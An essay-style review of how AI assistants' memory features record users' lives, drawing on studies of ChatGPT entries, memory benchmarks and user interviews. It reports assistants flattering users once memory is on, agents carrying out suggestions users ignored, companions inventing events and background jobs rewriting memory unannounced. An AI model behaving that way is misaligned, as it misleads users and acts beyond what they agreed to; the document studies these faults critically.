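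The page where users review their memory shows a summary of what dreaming has produced. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the page doesn't list individually. ChatGPT can therefore use a fact in a reply even though the page omits it. It also searches a user's history only when the search seems likely to improve the answer, so it can miss a fact that is in the history.

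OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by how well it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. These aims all concern how well ChatGPT can help in later conversations. Keeping an account of what someone's life was like in 2026 is not one of them, so any such account that survives is a by-product.

### Claude, Gemini and recorders

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction with Claude. In the older version, which some business customers still have, Claude summarises conversations and updates an overall synthesis every 24 hours. Claude began saving separate topics during the chat on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that users can read and edit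 one by one. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats when asked and link its answers to the original conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

A note written during a chat is easier to trace to its source than a synthesis of many chats, but the model has to pick out what matters before the outcome is clear.

By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as a user's health, religious beliefs or politics. It's unclear whether this includes the health of Helen's father, since Anthropic's list refers to "your health". Users can let Claude store these topics, but it won't save what they said before changing the setting, so if someone changes it halfway through an illness, Claude's record of the illness will start from that point.

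Gemini also remembers details from past chats, but Google puts more weight on searching the user's other material. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that when someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and past reservations for their tastes. Gemini 3's context window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words), but a person's emails and photos often take up many times more than that, so a step called context packing selects and condenses what the model receives. In June, Google gave Gemini's voice mode access to past chats and some connected apps, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

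An email is better evidence than a model's note because it is an original, dated document, but an assistant may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for his brother, after which Gemini suggests metal concerts to the user. Gemini may also assume that someone kept a book they returned the next day, because the order confirmation is still in their inbox. On its help page for the feature, Google tells users who want to connect Google Photos to switch on a setting that estimates missing locations, so if they later ask where a picture was taken, the answer may be an estimate.

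Amazon says its wearable recorder, Bee, processes conversations in real time and never stores the audio. It keeps a transcript and a summary, along with any voice notes the owner dictates. The summaries follow templates, so a lecture becomes a study plan and a client meeting becomes a list of next steps. Not storing the audio helps protect the privacy of everyone in the room. But if two people later disagree about what one of them said, they can't play it back, and the transcript may be wrong.

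Personal agents, which act on their owners' behalf, can also rewrite their memories in the background. One of them, OpenClaw, has an optional job that its developers, like OpenAI, call dreaming. Feng and colleagues found that the job gathers what the agent has recently recalled into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. Because OpenClaw is open source, an owner with some technical skill can read how the job works, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT.

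### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined what ChatGPT actually stored about its users, whereas the makers' documents explain what their systems are supposed to store. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The participants used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT data, then donated it. The 2,050 entries examined came from 65 of the participants and were saved memories written during chats, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT's newer background synthesis.

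The finding that ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without a request comes from a search for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" in the message just before each entry. The researchers found such words for only 84 entries. The search may have missed some requests, because the words listed in the paper are English and 48 of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the result substantially. The chats that produced entries contained 22,971 user messages, about eleven for every entry.

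The researchers classed 52% of entries as psychological, meaning that they described the user's mind. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over career decisions. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires, including ordinary preferences and goals, while only 14% recorded emotions and 7% experiences or perceptions. (An entry could count under more than one heading.) The researchers think ChatGPT records lasting traits more often than passing states because the traits are more useful in later conversations.

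The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, check each entry against the user's history for how well it matched what the user had said. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

The 9% in the bottom two groups comes to about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. One user attached a file and asked for a cover letter, and GPT-4o rated an entry giving the user's name as unsupported. Others were small inferences. When a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. The entry is probably true, but the user could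 have been making a playlist for someone else, as with the brother's concert tickets. An inferred entry can also be harmless. When a man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

The paper's summary gives a more favorable figure, that 84% of entries are "directly grounded in user context", and presents this as a sign of faithful representation. But the 84% is the average share of an entry's words that appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier entries that ChatGPT had written. "User likes Nirvana" could get a perfect score, because "Nirvana" is in the message and "user" and "likes" are almost certain to appear somewhere in months of chats and entries. "User hates Nirvana" could score just as well if the word "hates" appeared anywhere in that history.

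The overlap falls to 63% when the comparison covers only the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% for the triggering message alone. The researchers suggest that the higher figure for the full history may mean that earlier entries influence later ones. That is possible, but a longer text will also contain more of any sentence's words by chance. Low overlap doesn't show that an entry is wrong either, since a good paraphrase uses different words. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence because they at least concern meaning, but they also depend on context. The average fell from 4.25 out of 5 to 3.4 when GPT-4o saw only the triggering message. A person checking an entry against that message alone would often find too little there to decide whether the entry is right.

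## False, missing and outdated entries

In the study of 80 ChatGPT users, researchers could find false entries by comparing them with the users' chats, but they couldn't find missing ones because nobody had a list of everything in those people's lives that ChatGPT should have stored. To count omissions, researchers usually invent a person, generate years of conversations in which that person changes jobs and makes friends, and keep a key to every fact an assistant should hold at each point. They can use the key to see which step went wrong, although invented people probably explain themselves more clearly than real ones.

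### Errors in the source material

A wearable recorder has to turn sound into text before a model can extract anything from it. Speech recognition software can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty" or miss the end of "can't", and it sometimes produces a fluent sentence from silence. The model that writes the entries works from the transcript, where an invented sentence looks the same as a real one. Most tests of AI memory would miss these errors because they start from written conversations and treat them as correct.

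A model can also mistake whose life a chat describes, since people ask for help with a colleague's CV or write stories. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) draws on interviews with users of AI companions. One person described an AI putting personal academic details into documents about somebody else. Another had to tell a companion that a romantic episode it had invented for a fictional character did not exist.

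### Omissions and inventions

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. The researchers invented 20 people and wrote conversations that follow each of them through 10 to 20 years. The conversations run to about 30,000 exchanges and contain nearly 15,000 facts to store, from job titles to tastes in music. The researchers fed them to each system session by session, and GPT-4o marked the results against an answer key. The table shows what share of the facts each system stored, how many of its entries were accurate, how many changed facts it updated correctly, and how many questions GPT-4o answered correctly from what the system retrieved.

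| System | Facts stored | Entries accurate | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |

Zep has no figures for the first two columns because it doesn't let researchers see what it extracted from a given conversation. MemOS did best on three of the four measures. It comes from MemTensor, which employs most of the researchers.

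All the systems except MemOS stored fewer than half the facts, though they did better on the important ones. When the researchers weighted each fact by importance, Mem0's share rose from 43% to 65%. In a second version of the test, padded with mathematics and general knowledge questions, Mem0 stored 3% of the facts and MemOS stored 82%. The padded version may be closer to real use, since people ask assistants about many things besides themselves.

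The accuracy column probably exaggerates how much the systems made up. Mem0's entries were right 86% of the time when they corresponded to a fact in the key, but the published counts imply that its other entries were right only about 14% of the time. That is so low that GPT-4o was probably marking down some harmless extra entries along with the invented ones.

Some of the false entries came from the assistant's side of the conversation. The researchers had the assistant make false but plausible remarks, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, the user replies by talking about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores the claim about Mark. Systems ignored between 45% and 81% of the planted remarks. Memobase ignored the most, but it stored little of anything. GAIA's developers guard against this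 error by not counting the assistant's words as evidence.

Language models also leave out a great deal when they choose what to store without one of these systems. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models on remembering how a person and an assistant work together. The 16 open-weight models captured an average of 15% of what they should have, and only 54% of what they stored was right.

An entry can also combine true facts into a false statement. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 entries produced by two memory-writing systems, half from the HaluMem conversations and half from another public set. They split each entry into the claims that must hold for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved there, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. An entry failed if any of its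 claims lacked support.

The passages the systems cited as sources fully supported only about half the entries. Liu and Zhao then searched the earlier conversations for up to 12 more passages per entry and found support for about 60% of the remaining entries. Depending on the set, 17% to 21% of all entries still lacked support. Models did most of the judging, but human reviewers agreed with them on 96% of a sample.

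One failure involved a fictional woman called Sharon Brown, who hoped to set up a sports academy and, on another occasion, described her friends and contacts as supportive. The entry recorded that she was "actively building" the academy with their support.

GPT-4o rated only 9% of the real ChatGPT entries as weakly supported or worse. Liu and Zhao's rate is about twice as high, at least partly because their test is stricter. GPT-4o gave each entry a single rating, and might well have rated an entry like Sharon Brown's as good. Human memory isn't clearly less accurate than these entries. Nearly all the details that Diamond's participants recalled were correct, although an entry usually contains several details and so has more chances to include an error.

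A system could have a second model check each entry before storing it. Liu and Zhao tried this with three fairly small open-weight models, which accepted 59% to almost 90% of the unsupported entries, depending on the model and the method. One of them, Qwen, accepted 77% of the unsupported entries and 91% of the supported ones when it checked every part of an entry against the wider history. A fifth of the entries were unsupported to begin with, so this check would lower that share only to about 17%. Asking for more checks could also make a model reject supported entries. When Liu and Zhao added four further points to verify, all of them true, the share of supported entries that Gemma accepted fell from 93% to under 3%. Larger models may check entries more accurately.

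Even a low error rate produces many false entries in a large record. GPT-4o rated 4% of real ChatGPT entries as unsupported or contradicted. If 4% of the entries in a 500-entry record are false, the record contains 20 false entries. If an answer draws on ten entries picked at random, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Many of those answers would still be fine, since a wrong entry about someone's taste in music won't affect advice about a visa.

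### Entries that go out of date

An entry can become false without anyone changing it. People interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* described AI companions that acted as if the user still had a cold weeks later, or treated a passing mood as permanent. One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

In HaluMem, systems correctly updated between 5% and 62% of the facts that had changed. When they failed, they nearly always missed the change rather than recording a wrong fact. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to earlier omissions, where the system had never stored the original fact, such as a job title, and so had nothing to update.

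People often imply a change without stating it. If someone mentions selling their car, the entry "The user drives to work" may be out of date, even though they said nothing about their commute. *MemDerive* (2026), which tested memory systems on data that changed over time, found that they updated their answers after 82% of explicitly stated changes but only 41% of implied ones. They kept 91% to 93% of the answers that should have stayed the same. By the end, each system still had at least 66 of the 106 changes wrong, so later conversations mostly didn't correct the errors.

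*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old entry only by implication. Models sometimes kept relying on an entry after recognising that it was outdated. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true, such as someone who has sold their car asking where to park at work. People are unlikely to forget selling a car, but someone who consults the record because their own memory is hazy may well build an outdated assumption into a question, and these results suggest that the assistant will often accept it.

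Correcting an entry doesn't correct the conclusions a model has drawn from it. If Helen's assistant had inferred from her training that she wanted high-energy meals, it might keep suggesting them after recording that she had dropped out of the race. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in the record, and the model answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. When they also removed the conclusion, it answered 99.6% correctly. The longer an error had gone unnoticed, the more conclusions were based on it.

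Noticing that an entry needs changing may not be enough to correct it either. *MemShift* (2026) scored detection and repair separately, and found that detecting a change helped only as far as the model could work out the new version. Models failed to do so when an entry depended on the person's own definition of something. For example, if a man counts himself as a regular runner only when he runs three times a week, a model has to apply his rule to his recent runs to tell whether "regular runner" still fits. Like most of these tests, this one used invented lives, and the main models it tested were small.

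Deployed software can fail for simpler reasons. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion, after people had used it. Lita's software was supposed to compare each new observation about a person with earlier ones, then raise or lower its confidence or flag a contradiction, but it counted two observations as related only if they shared at least three words. Across 402 observations, confidence never moved from its starting value of 0.3, and the software flagged no contradictions. By the end of the study, it had discarded 73.6% of the observations. Lita's separate store of 253 plain facts worked. The participants seem to have sensed the difference, because they credited Lita's recall but didn't endorse Lita's claim that they had changed it.

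Updating an entry can also erase information worth keeping. *PACMI* (2026) describes a model that replaced "accountant" with "data scientist" in its entry for a user who had changed profession. When the researchers asked about the earlier profession, the model answered that it was unspecified.

### Plans that turn into events

OpenAI uses its Singapore example to illustrate how its new system is meant to fix outdated entries. With the outdated entry, which still says "You're going", a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. The new system changes the entry to "You went", and ChatGPT recommends restaurants near the user's home.

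The fact that a trip's dates have passed doesn't show that the user travelled. If the user fell ill and cancelled through the airline's website, a background update could still record the trip as a dated event that happened, unless they told ChatGPT or it could see the cancellation email. The announcement doesn't discuss cancelled trips, and the system may look for other evidence before it changes the tense. An entry that kept the wording "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went.

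Cancelled plans may be fairly common in these records. People need help with an itinerary before a trip, but they have less reason to tell an assistant afterwards how it went or that it didn't happen.

Liu and Zhao studied entries that models extracted and then repeatedly rewrote. They counted changes in when something happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or done. When Gemma first extracted the entries, 8% had a timing error and 16% had the wrong status. By the fourth round, the figures were 70% and 78%. Qwen started a little lower and ended at 91% and 93%. The researchers caution that the entries and the writing settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, the later error rates are high enough to make a much-rewritten entry a poor guide to whether a plan was carried out.

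*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of rewriting. The researchers took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes, each requiring the solver to work out a rule from examples. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write notes on how to solve such puzzles, updating the notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about half of the same puzzles using its notes. When it wrote the notes from the whole set at once, it still solved all of them, even after repeated refreshes. The source material was the same in both cases, so updating the notes one puzzle at a time must have caused the decline.

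Other models' scores rose and fell similarly when the models managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a different set of puzzles without memory. Its score rose to 80% with notes, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

The percentages don't carry over to a personal record, because these notes held lessons about puzzles, not facts about people. A date of birth, for example, needs no generalising and may survive any number of rewrites. But Zhang and colleagues found that the notes lost the conditions under which a lesson applied. That fault could easily affect a personal record, where "isn't drinking while on antibiotics" might become "doesn't drink".

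Small losses add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite keeps a given detail 98% of the time, the chance that the detail survives 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An assistant that revised its summary every day, as the older version of Claude does, would reach 50 rewrites in just over seven weeks. This calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk. But a model might drop vulnerable details early and keep the rest for years, and one that goes back to the original chats can restore what an earlier rewrite lost. The entries that Liu and Zhao followed, however, seem to have changed much faster than 2% a round.

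### From the entry to the answer

A correct entry is no use if the software doesn't retrieve it. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested the effect of each kind of error by deliberately introducing errors at different steps, using a single model and 20 conversations. When retrieval missed the entry a question needed, 45% of the answers were wrong. When retrieval found the needed entry, 8% were wrong, whether or not it also returned distracting entries.

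Distorted entries raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of them were still in the record at the end of the conversation. The model quoted the distorted entry in 97% of the wrong answers that followed. A user who asked the assistant how it knew would have seen a stored entry that matched the answer, and might have taken it as confirmation.

Questions about a life often need several entries, which makes retrieval harder. In *DyadMem*, the leading models' top result was relevant for 85% to 89% of questions, but they retrieved fewer than 63% of the entries they needed. Models answered 79% to 96% of questions correctly when given the right entries, but when they had to do every step themselves, average accuracy fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. Most of the errors therefore arise before the model starts writing its answer.

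A missing entry and a false one can lower a test score equally. On questions that depended on one entry, Liu and Zhao found that removing or distorting that entry each raised the model's failure rate by more than 80 percentage points. A missing entry is usually safer for the person asking, provided the assistant admits it doesn't know, but assistants don't always admit it. The systems in HaluMem left 18% to 35% of questions unanswered for lack of information, but they answered another 15% to 30% wrongly.

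OpenAI's own tests cover the whole process in ChatGPT, from the chat to the later answer. One measures recall, with questions like the one about underwater photography. According to The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's recall score was 67.9% in 2025 and rose to 82.8% with the new system. A second test measures whether ChatGPT follows preferences, for example by suggesting meat-free dishes to a vegetarian. Its score on that test rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 55.3% and then 71.3%. The test of staying current uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, and ChatGPT scored 75.1% on it in 2026.

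These are large improvements in two years, and they were measured on the product itself, unlike the results for Mem0 or Gemma. ChatGPT still fails about one in six recall questions and one in four questions about what is current. It could fail much less often in ordinary chats, since OpenAI chose questions that depend on memory. ChatGPT can also score well despite having a false record of the past. If it wrongly recorded that someone went to Singapore, it would still pass a test that asked it to find them dinner near home, because they are at home whether or not they went.

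## How the record selects and interprets a life

A record can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Suppose Helen opens her assistant's memory page at the end of 2026 to see what it holds about her spring. It correctly lists her father's stay in hospital, the race she withdrew from, her search for cheap parking near the ward and her questions about his diet. But Helen also spent long afternoons talking to her father by his bed, which she thinks of as some of the best hours they ever had together. She didn't need help with them, so she never mentioned them to the assistant.

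Editorializing means selecting, interpreting or colouring a life without stating anything plainly false. Checking entries one at a time, as HaluMem did, won't reveal it, because each entry would pass. Nobody could write an answer key for a balanced record, since people disagree about what matters in a life, including their own. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, but mostly with invented users or texts not written for an assistant.

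### Problems, tasks and whatever looks useful

Users make the first selection through what they bring to an assistant. They ask for help writing a letter or identifying a rash, but have little reason to report that the rash cleared up or that they had a pleasant Sunday. A record of their chats will therefore overrepresent their difficulties.

The software then selects from what they typed. *MemReader* (2026), which describes a model trained to write entries, calls this step selective compression based on future usefulness and notes that it involves value judgment. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT's saved memories favours preferences, recurring tasks and facts that the user asks ChatGPT to keep. The policy excludes trivial and short-lived facts. It also excludes sensitive facts, such as health information, unless the user asks ChatGPT to save them.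 In practice, 35% of the participants had health information in their entries.

Leaving out short-lived facts makes sense for a tool, but much of autobiographical memory consists of them. An assistant that follows OpenAI's policy would keep much of the upper layers of Conway's model but very little of the lowest, which holds fragments of experience. The small shares of ChatGPT entries that recorded emotions or experiences fit this pattern.

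Assistants also keep things their users consider unimportant. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, the 20 participants generally found ChatGPT's memories of them accurate, but several said that some entries were outdated or came from one-off conversations that meant little to them. A plain list can give minor and major events equal space, such as an evening spent helping a neighbour with a visa form and a marriage.

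### From a remark to a trait

One of the eight people who discussed memory in the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* said that an AI companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. Another had confided in a companion so often that it inferred they wanted a listener rather than a guide. "I do not need him to be a listener," they said. Both inferences had some basis in what the users had told the companions, but the companions treated something that was true on some occasions as a description of the person. The first user said that explicitly correcting the companion could help.

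An assistant that selects memories for usefulness is more likely to record a single event as a general trait. "The user was quiet at a party on Saturday" will rarely help with a later request, while "The user is introverted" could affect advice about jobs, holidays and dating. The broader entry looks more useful, even though the user's words support it less well.

Some remarks have no single clear meaning. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, give the example "it is what it is, I guess", which might express distress or very little. They propose that a model should settle the meaning when it stores the remark, label the emotion separately and keep the original wording. They accept that this could preserve a wrong interpretation, because they want different models to interpret an entry consistently, whether or not the interpretation is right. In a trial with 176 invented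 memories, three models agreed slightly more about the emotions in the rewritten versions, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Keeping the original wording still seems worthwhile, because the user can check the label against it.

An assistant's interpretation can also be better than the person's own. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their ratings of their own traits with those an AI inferred from their communications. One participant, who had said they didn't often make people laugh, changed their mind after seeing examples of it. Another decided they had underestimated how talkative they were. In 24% of 411 comparisons, participants looked for a middle ground between the two ratings. They could check the AI's ratings against the examples it showed them, but someone who finds only the word "introverted"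 on a memory page has no examples to check it against.

### Suggestions recorded as the user's wishes

An assistant makes many suggestions that the user neither accepts nor rejects. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal agents remember the difference between a suggestion and an agreement. In one example, the agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking first. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user agreed and ask if not.

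The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind, each with several versions, and placed them within histories of 18 conversations spread over several months. They used the scenarios to test two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. With the model Qwen, switching memory on raised the share of ignored suggestions that the agents carried out by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. With DeepSeek, the increases were 6 and 4 points. The stored entries help explain these increases. Of the ignored suggestions that remained in memory, 86% to 100%, depending on the agent and model, were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

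These conversations were invented, but in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

A standing order about sales pitches matters little to anyone's life story. But suppose an assistant suggested that Helen take a year off running while she looked after her father, and she changed the subject. If the record says that she planned the year off, she may later find it listed among decisions she did make and not recognise it as the assistant's idea. After only a week, participants in Zindulka's study had trouble saying which ideas had come from the chatbot.

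Keeping the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem. When the agents could see the full history, 71% of their errors occurred with the necessary evidence available. Explicitly labelling whether the user had accepted each suggestion worked much better. The researchers tested models on pairs of cases, one where the user had accepted a suggestion and one where the user had ignored it. A model succeeded only if it acted on the suggestion in the first case and asked before acting on it in the second. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek succeeded on 7% of pairs when it saw only the suggestions, and on 73% when it also saw whether the user had accepted them.

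### Answers that take the user's side

Stored entries also affect the tone of later answers. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used 200 test items in which something stored about the user, such as a belief, should not have influenced the answer. They ran six language models without memory and then with each of four memory systems. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or above as a failure.

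The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, depending on the system. (Averaging the paper's figures for individual models gives slightly higher rates, about 40% to 45%.) The models differed widely. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%, while that of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%. Because the researchers used items designed to provoke sycophancy, rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

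Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the effect to extraction. They had one model play a user with a mistaken belief and another play the assistant, passed the conversation to a memory system, and then asked a question whose answer the belief could affect. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's mistaken answer. The table gives the results for moral dilemmas on which most people agree.

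| How the conversation went | Model sees the whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supports the user's mistaken view | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant disagrees, user doesn't concede | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant disagrees, user concedes | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had objected, because the system mostly kept the user's claims and dropped the assistant's replies. If a user argues that it's fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant explains why it isn't, the entry might record only the user's opinion. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer at most 4% of the time with any of the three systems. When the user had been right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the moral answers that models had initially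 got wrong.

The researchers tried two ways of adding the assistant's side of the conversation to Mem0's record. When they passed its replies to Mem0 as if the user had written them, the failure rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 20%. But the entries often merged the user's mistake and the assistant's correction into one contradictory opinion attributed to the user. Replacing the entries with a summary that stated who had said what lowered the rate to 13%. Bensal and colleagues warn that such summaries would probably get worse as they accumulate, since nothing reconciles new ones with old ones.

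All these users were simulated, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. A model condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. The researchers then asked several models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

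Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers when it had no information about them. A memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. When the first three models were given the full conversations instead, their rates rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profiles' contents.

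People may well ask an assistant about their own old quarrels in similar terms. Even if the record of what happened is accurate, the assistant may still be too ready to tell them they did nothing wrong.

### What happens to feeling and emphasis in a summary

ChatGPT's background synthesis and Bee's notes condense what people said. Several studies have measured how models affect a text's sentiment, emphasis or certainty when they summarise it.

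- **Sentiment.** Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that about 22% of summaries of news interviews and product reviews had a different sentiment from the original. Outright reversals were rare. Positive reviews most often became neutral, and news interviews moved between neutral and negative in both directions. The models were mostly small and are now old.
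- **Emphasis.** Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by people. The models' versions often framed the events more, which means that they steered the reader's interpretation through what they stressed or left out.
- **Certainty.** *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that many models made scientific findings sound more general than the original papers did. Asking them to be accurate made this worse. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

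None of these three studies used diaries or private conversations. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025) comes closer, since it rates model-written summaries of counselling dialogues on how well they capture qualities such as empathy.

The best evidence on personal material concerns rewriting, which discards far less of the content than summarizing does. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, including oral histories and posts about people's own lives. An automatic comparison found that the meaning stayed largely the same, but the narrators seemed more distant from their experiences. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common (*d* = 0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "realization". Words such as "because" became less common (*d* = −0.47), much as "because" became "while" in the entry about Helen's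 race. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes to style by about a third on average, but they still added hindsight and removed explicit reasons.

A person who wrote in the middle of a bad week may therefore get back an account that reads as if they had already made sense of it. Models can add negative language as well as positive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models' edits to essays about self-driving cars increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. Edits by people barely changed either.

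Some people notice when a model speaks for them in this way. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied AI that reworded participants' own thoughts in the first person to help them see a situation differently. One participant described the AI as "twisting my words" when it replaced their feelings with positive ones. Another objected that the AI knew nothing about them beyond the text they had written. These participants had just written the originals, whereas someone reading a summary of a conversation from three years ago may no longer remember their feelings well enough to object.

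### Whose purposes shape the selection

Companies increasingly describe memory as a way of knowing the user. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces this change through their announcements. In February 2024, OpenAI said that memory "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025, the head of Microsoft AI was writing that its assistant Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". The earlier description is closer to the published rule about usefulness. An assistant can save people a lot of repetition without having a fair picture of them, and users who take the later description literally may expect one even though nobody designed the software to produce it.

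What software records about a user depends partly on its purpose. Feng and colleagues compared four open-source companions with four assistants that used similar memory mechanisms. The assistants mostly used memory to continue tasks. The companions more often stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, and tended to record a user's refusals as part of the relationship's history. If someone told both that they were too tired to talk, the assistant might store nothing, while the companion might store that the user had been pulling away.

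Commercial motives are harder to detect. A company that sells advertising has a reason to remember what people want to buy, and a company that wants people to return every day has a reason to remember what worries them. But an entry such as "The user wants a sofa for under £600" would be equally useful to Helen and to a furniture shop. Readers can't tell from the entries alone whether advertising or engagement influenced what the model saved. They would need to examine the model's instructions and training, which ChatGPT's users can't do.

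### Diaries, families and minds select too

No account of a life can include everything, so it would be unfair to criticise an assistant's record for being selective. Many diarists write mainly when they are unhappy. Families retell the story of the holiday when the tent blew away and avoid the one when the parents nearly separated. People's own memories tend to flatter them, as with the students who forgot their D grades. An assistant is not recording its own past, so it lacks this reason to flatter. If it stores a grade from an uploaded transcript, it may preserve one that the user would have remembered as higher.

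Still, people can partly allow for these other biases. A diarist knows, at least roughly, why she wrote on some days and not on others. Relatives, like an assistant, choose what to retell on someone else's behalf, but their listeners know them and can ask another relative for a different version. An assistant's user rarely sees it choose. A memory page can list what the software kept, but it doesn't list what was passed over, and a general statement that the software keeps "useful" information doesn't explain why one remark became an entry and another didn't.

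Assistants may also give many people's lives the same slant, whereas different diarists and families leave out different things. In van Nuenen's study, models from three companies all shifted each of the 13 main style features he measured in the same direction as one another, and the rewritten stories were more alike than the originals. If models do something similar when they write entries, comparing two assistants' records would be a poor way to find what both had left out.

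## How a record is lost, locked in or altered

Neisser and Harsch kept paper questionnaires, but an assistant's record usually sits on a company's servers or a single device, behind an account, in a form the company can change. The user can lose the whole record at once, or lose the ability to find anything in it. Entries that someone wants to delete also sometimes survive in copies they don't know about.

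### Records that disappeared

One of the larger recent losses involved Timeline, an optional Google Maps feature that logs where a user goes. From the first week of March 2025, people began finding days with no recorded visits, in some cases going back years. Google told 9to5Google that a brief technical issue had deleted data for "some people", without saying how many. It emailed those affected, urging them to restore their data from a backup, according to Android Authority's *Google says it may have accidentally deleted your Google Maps Timeline data* (2025). Nearly everyone with an encrypted backup could do this, but nobody else could. GB News' *Google Maps users have noticed their Timeline location data has vanished* describes one user who lost more than ten years of travel history.

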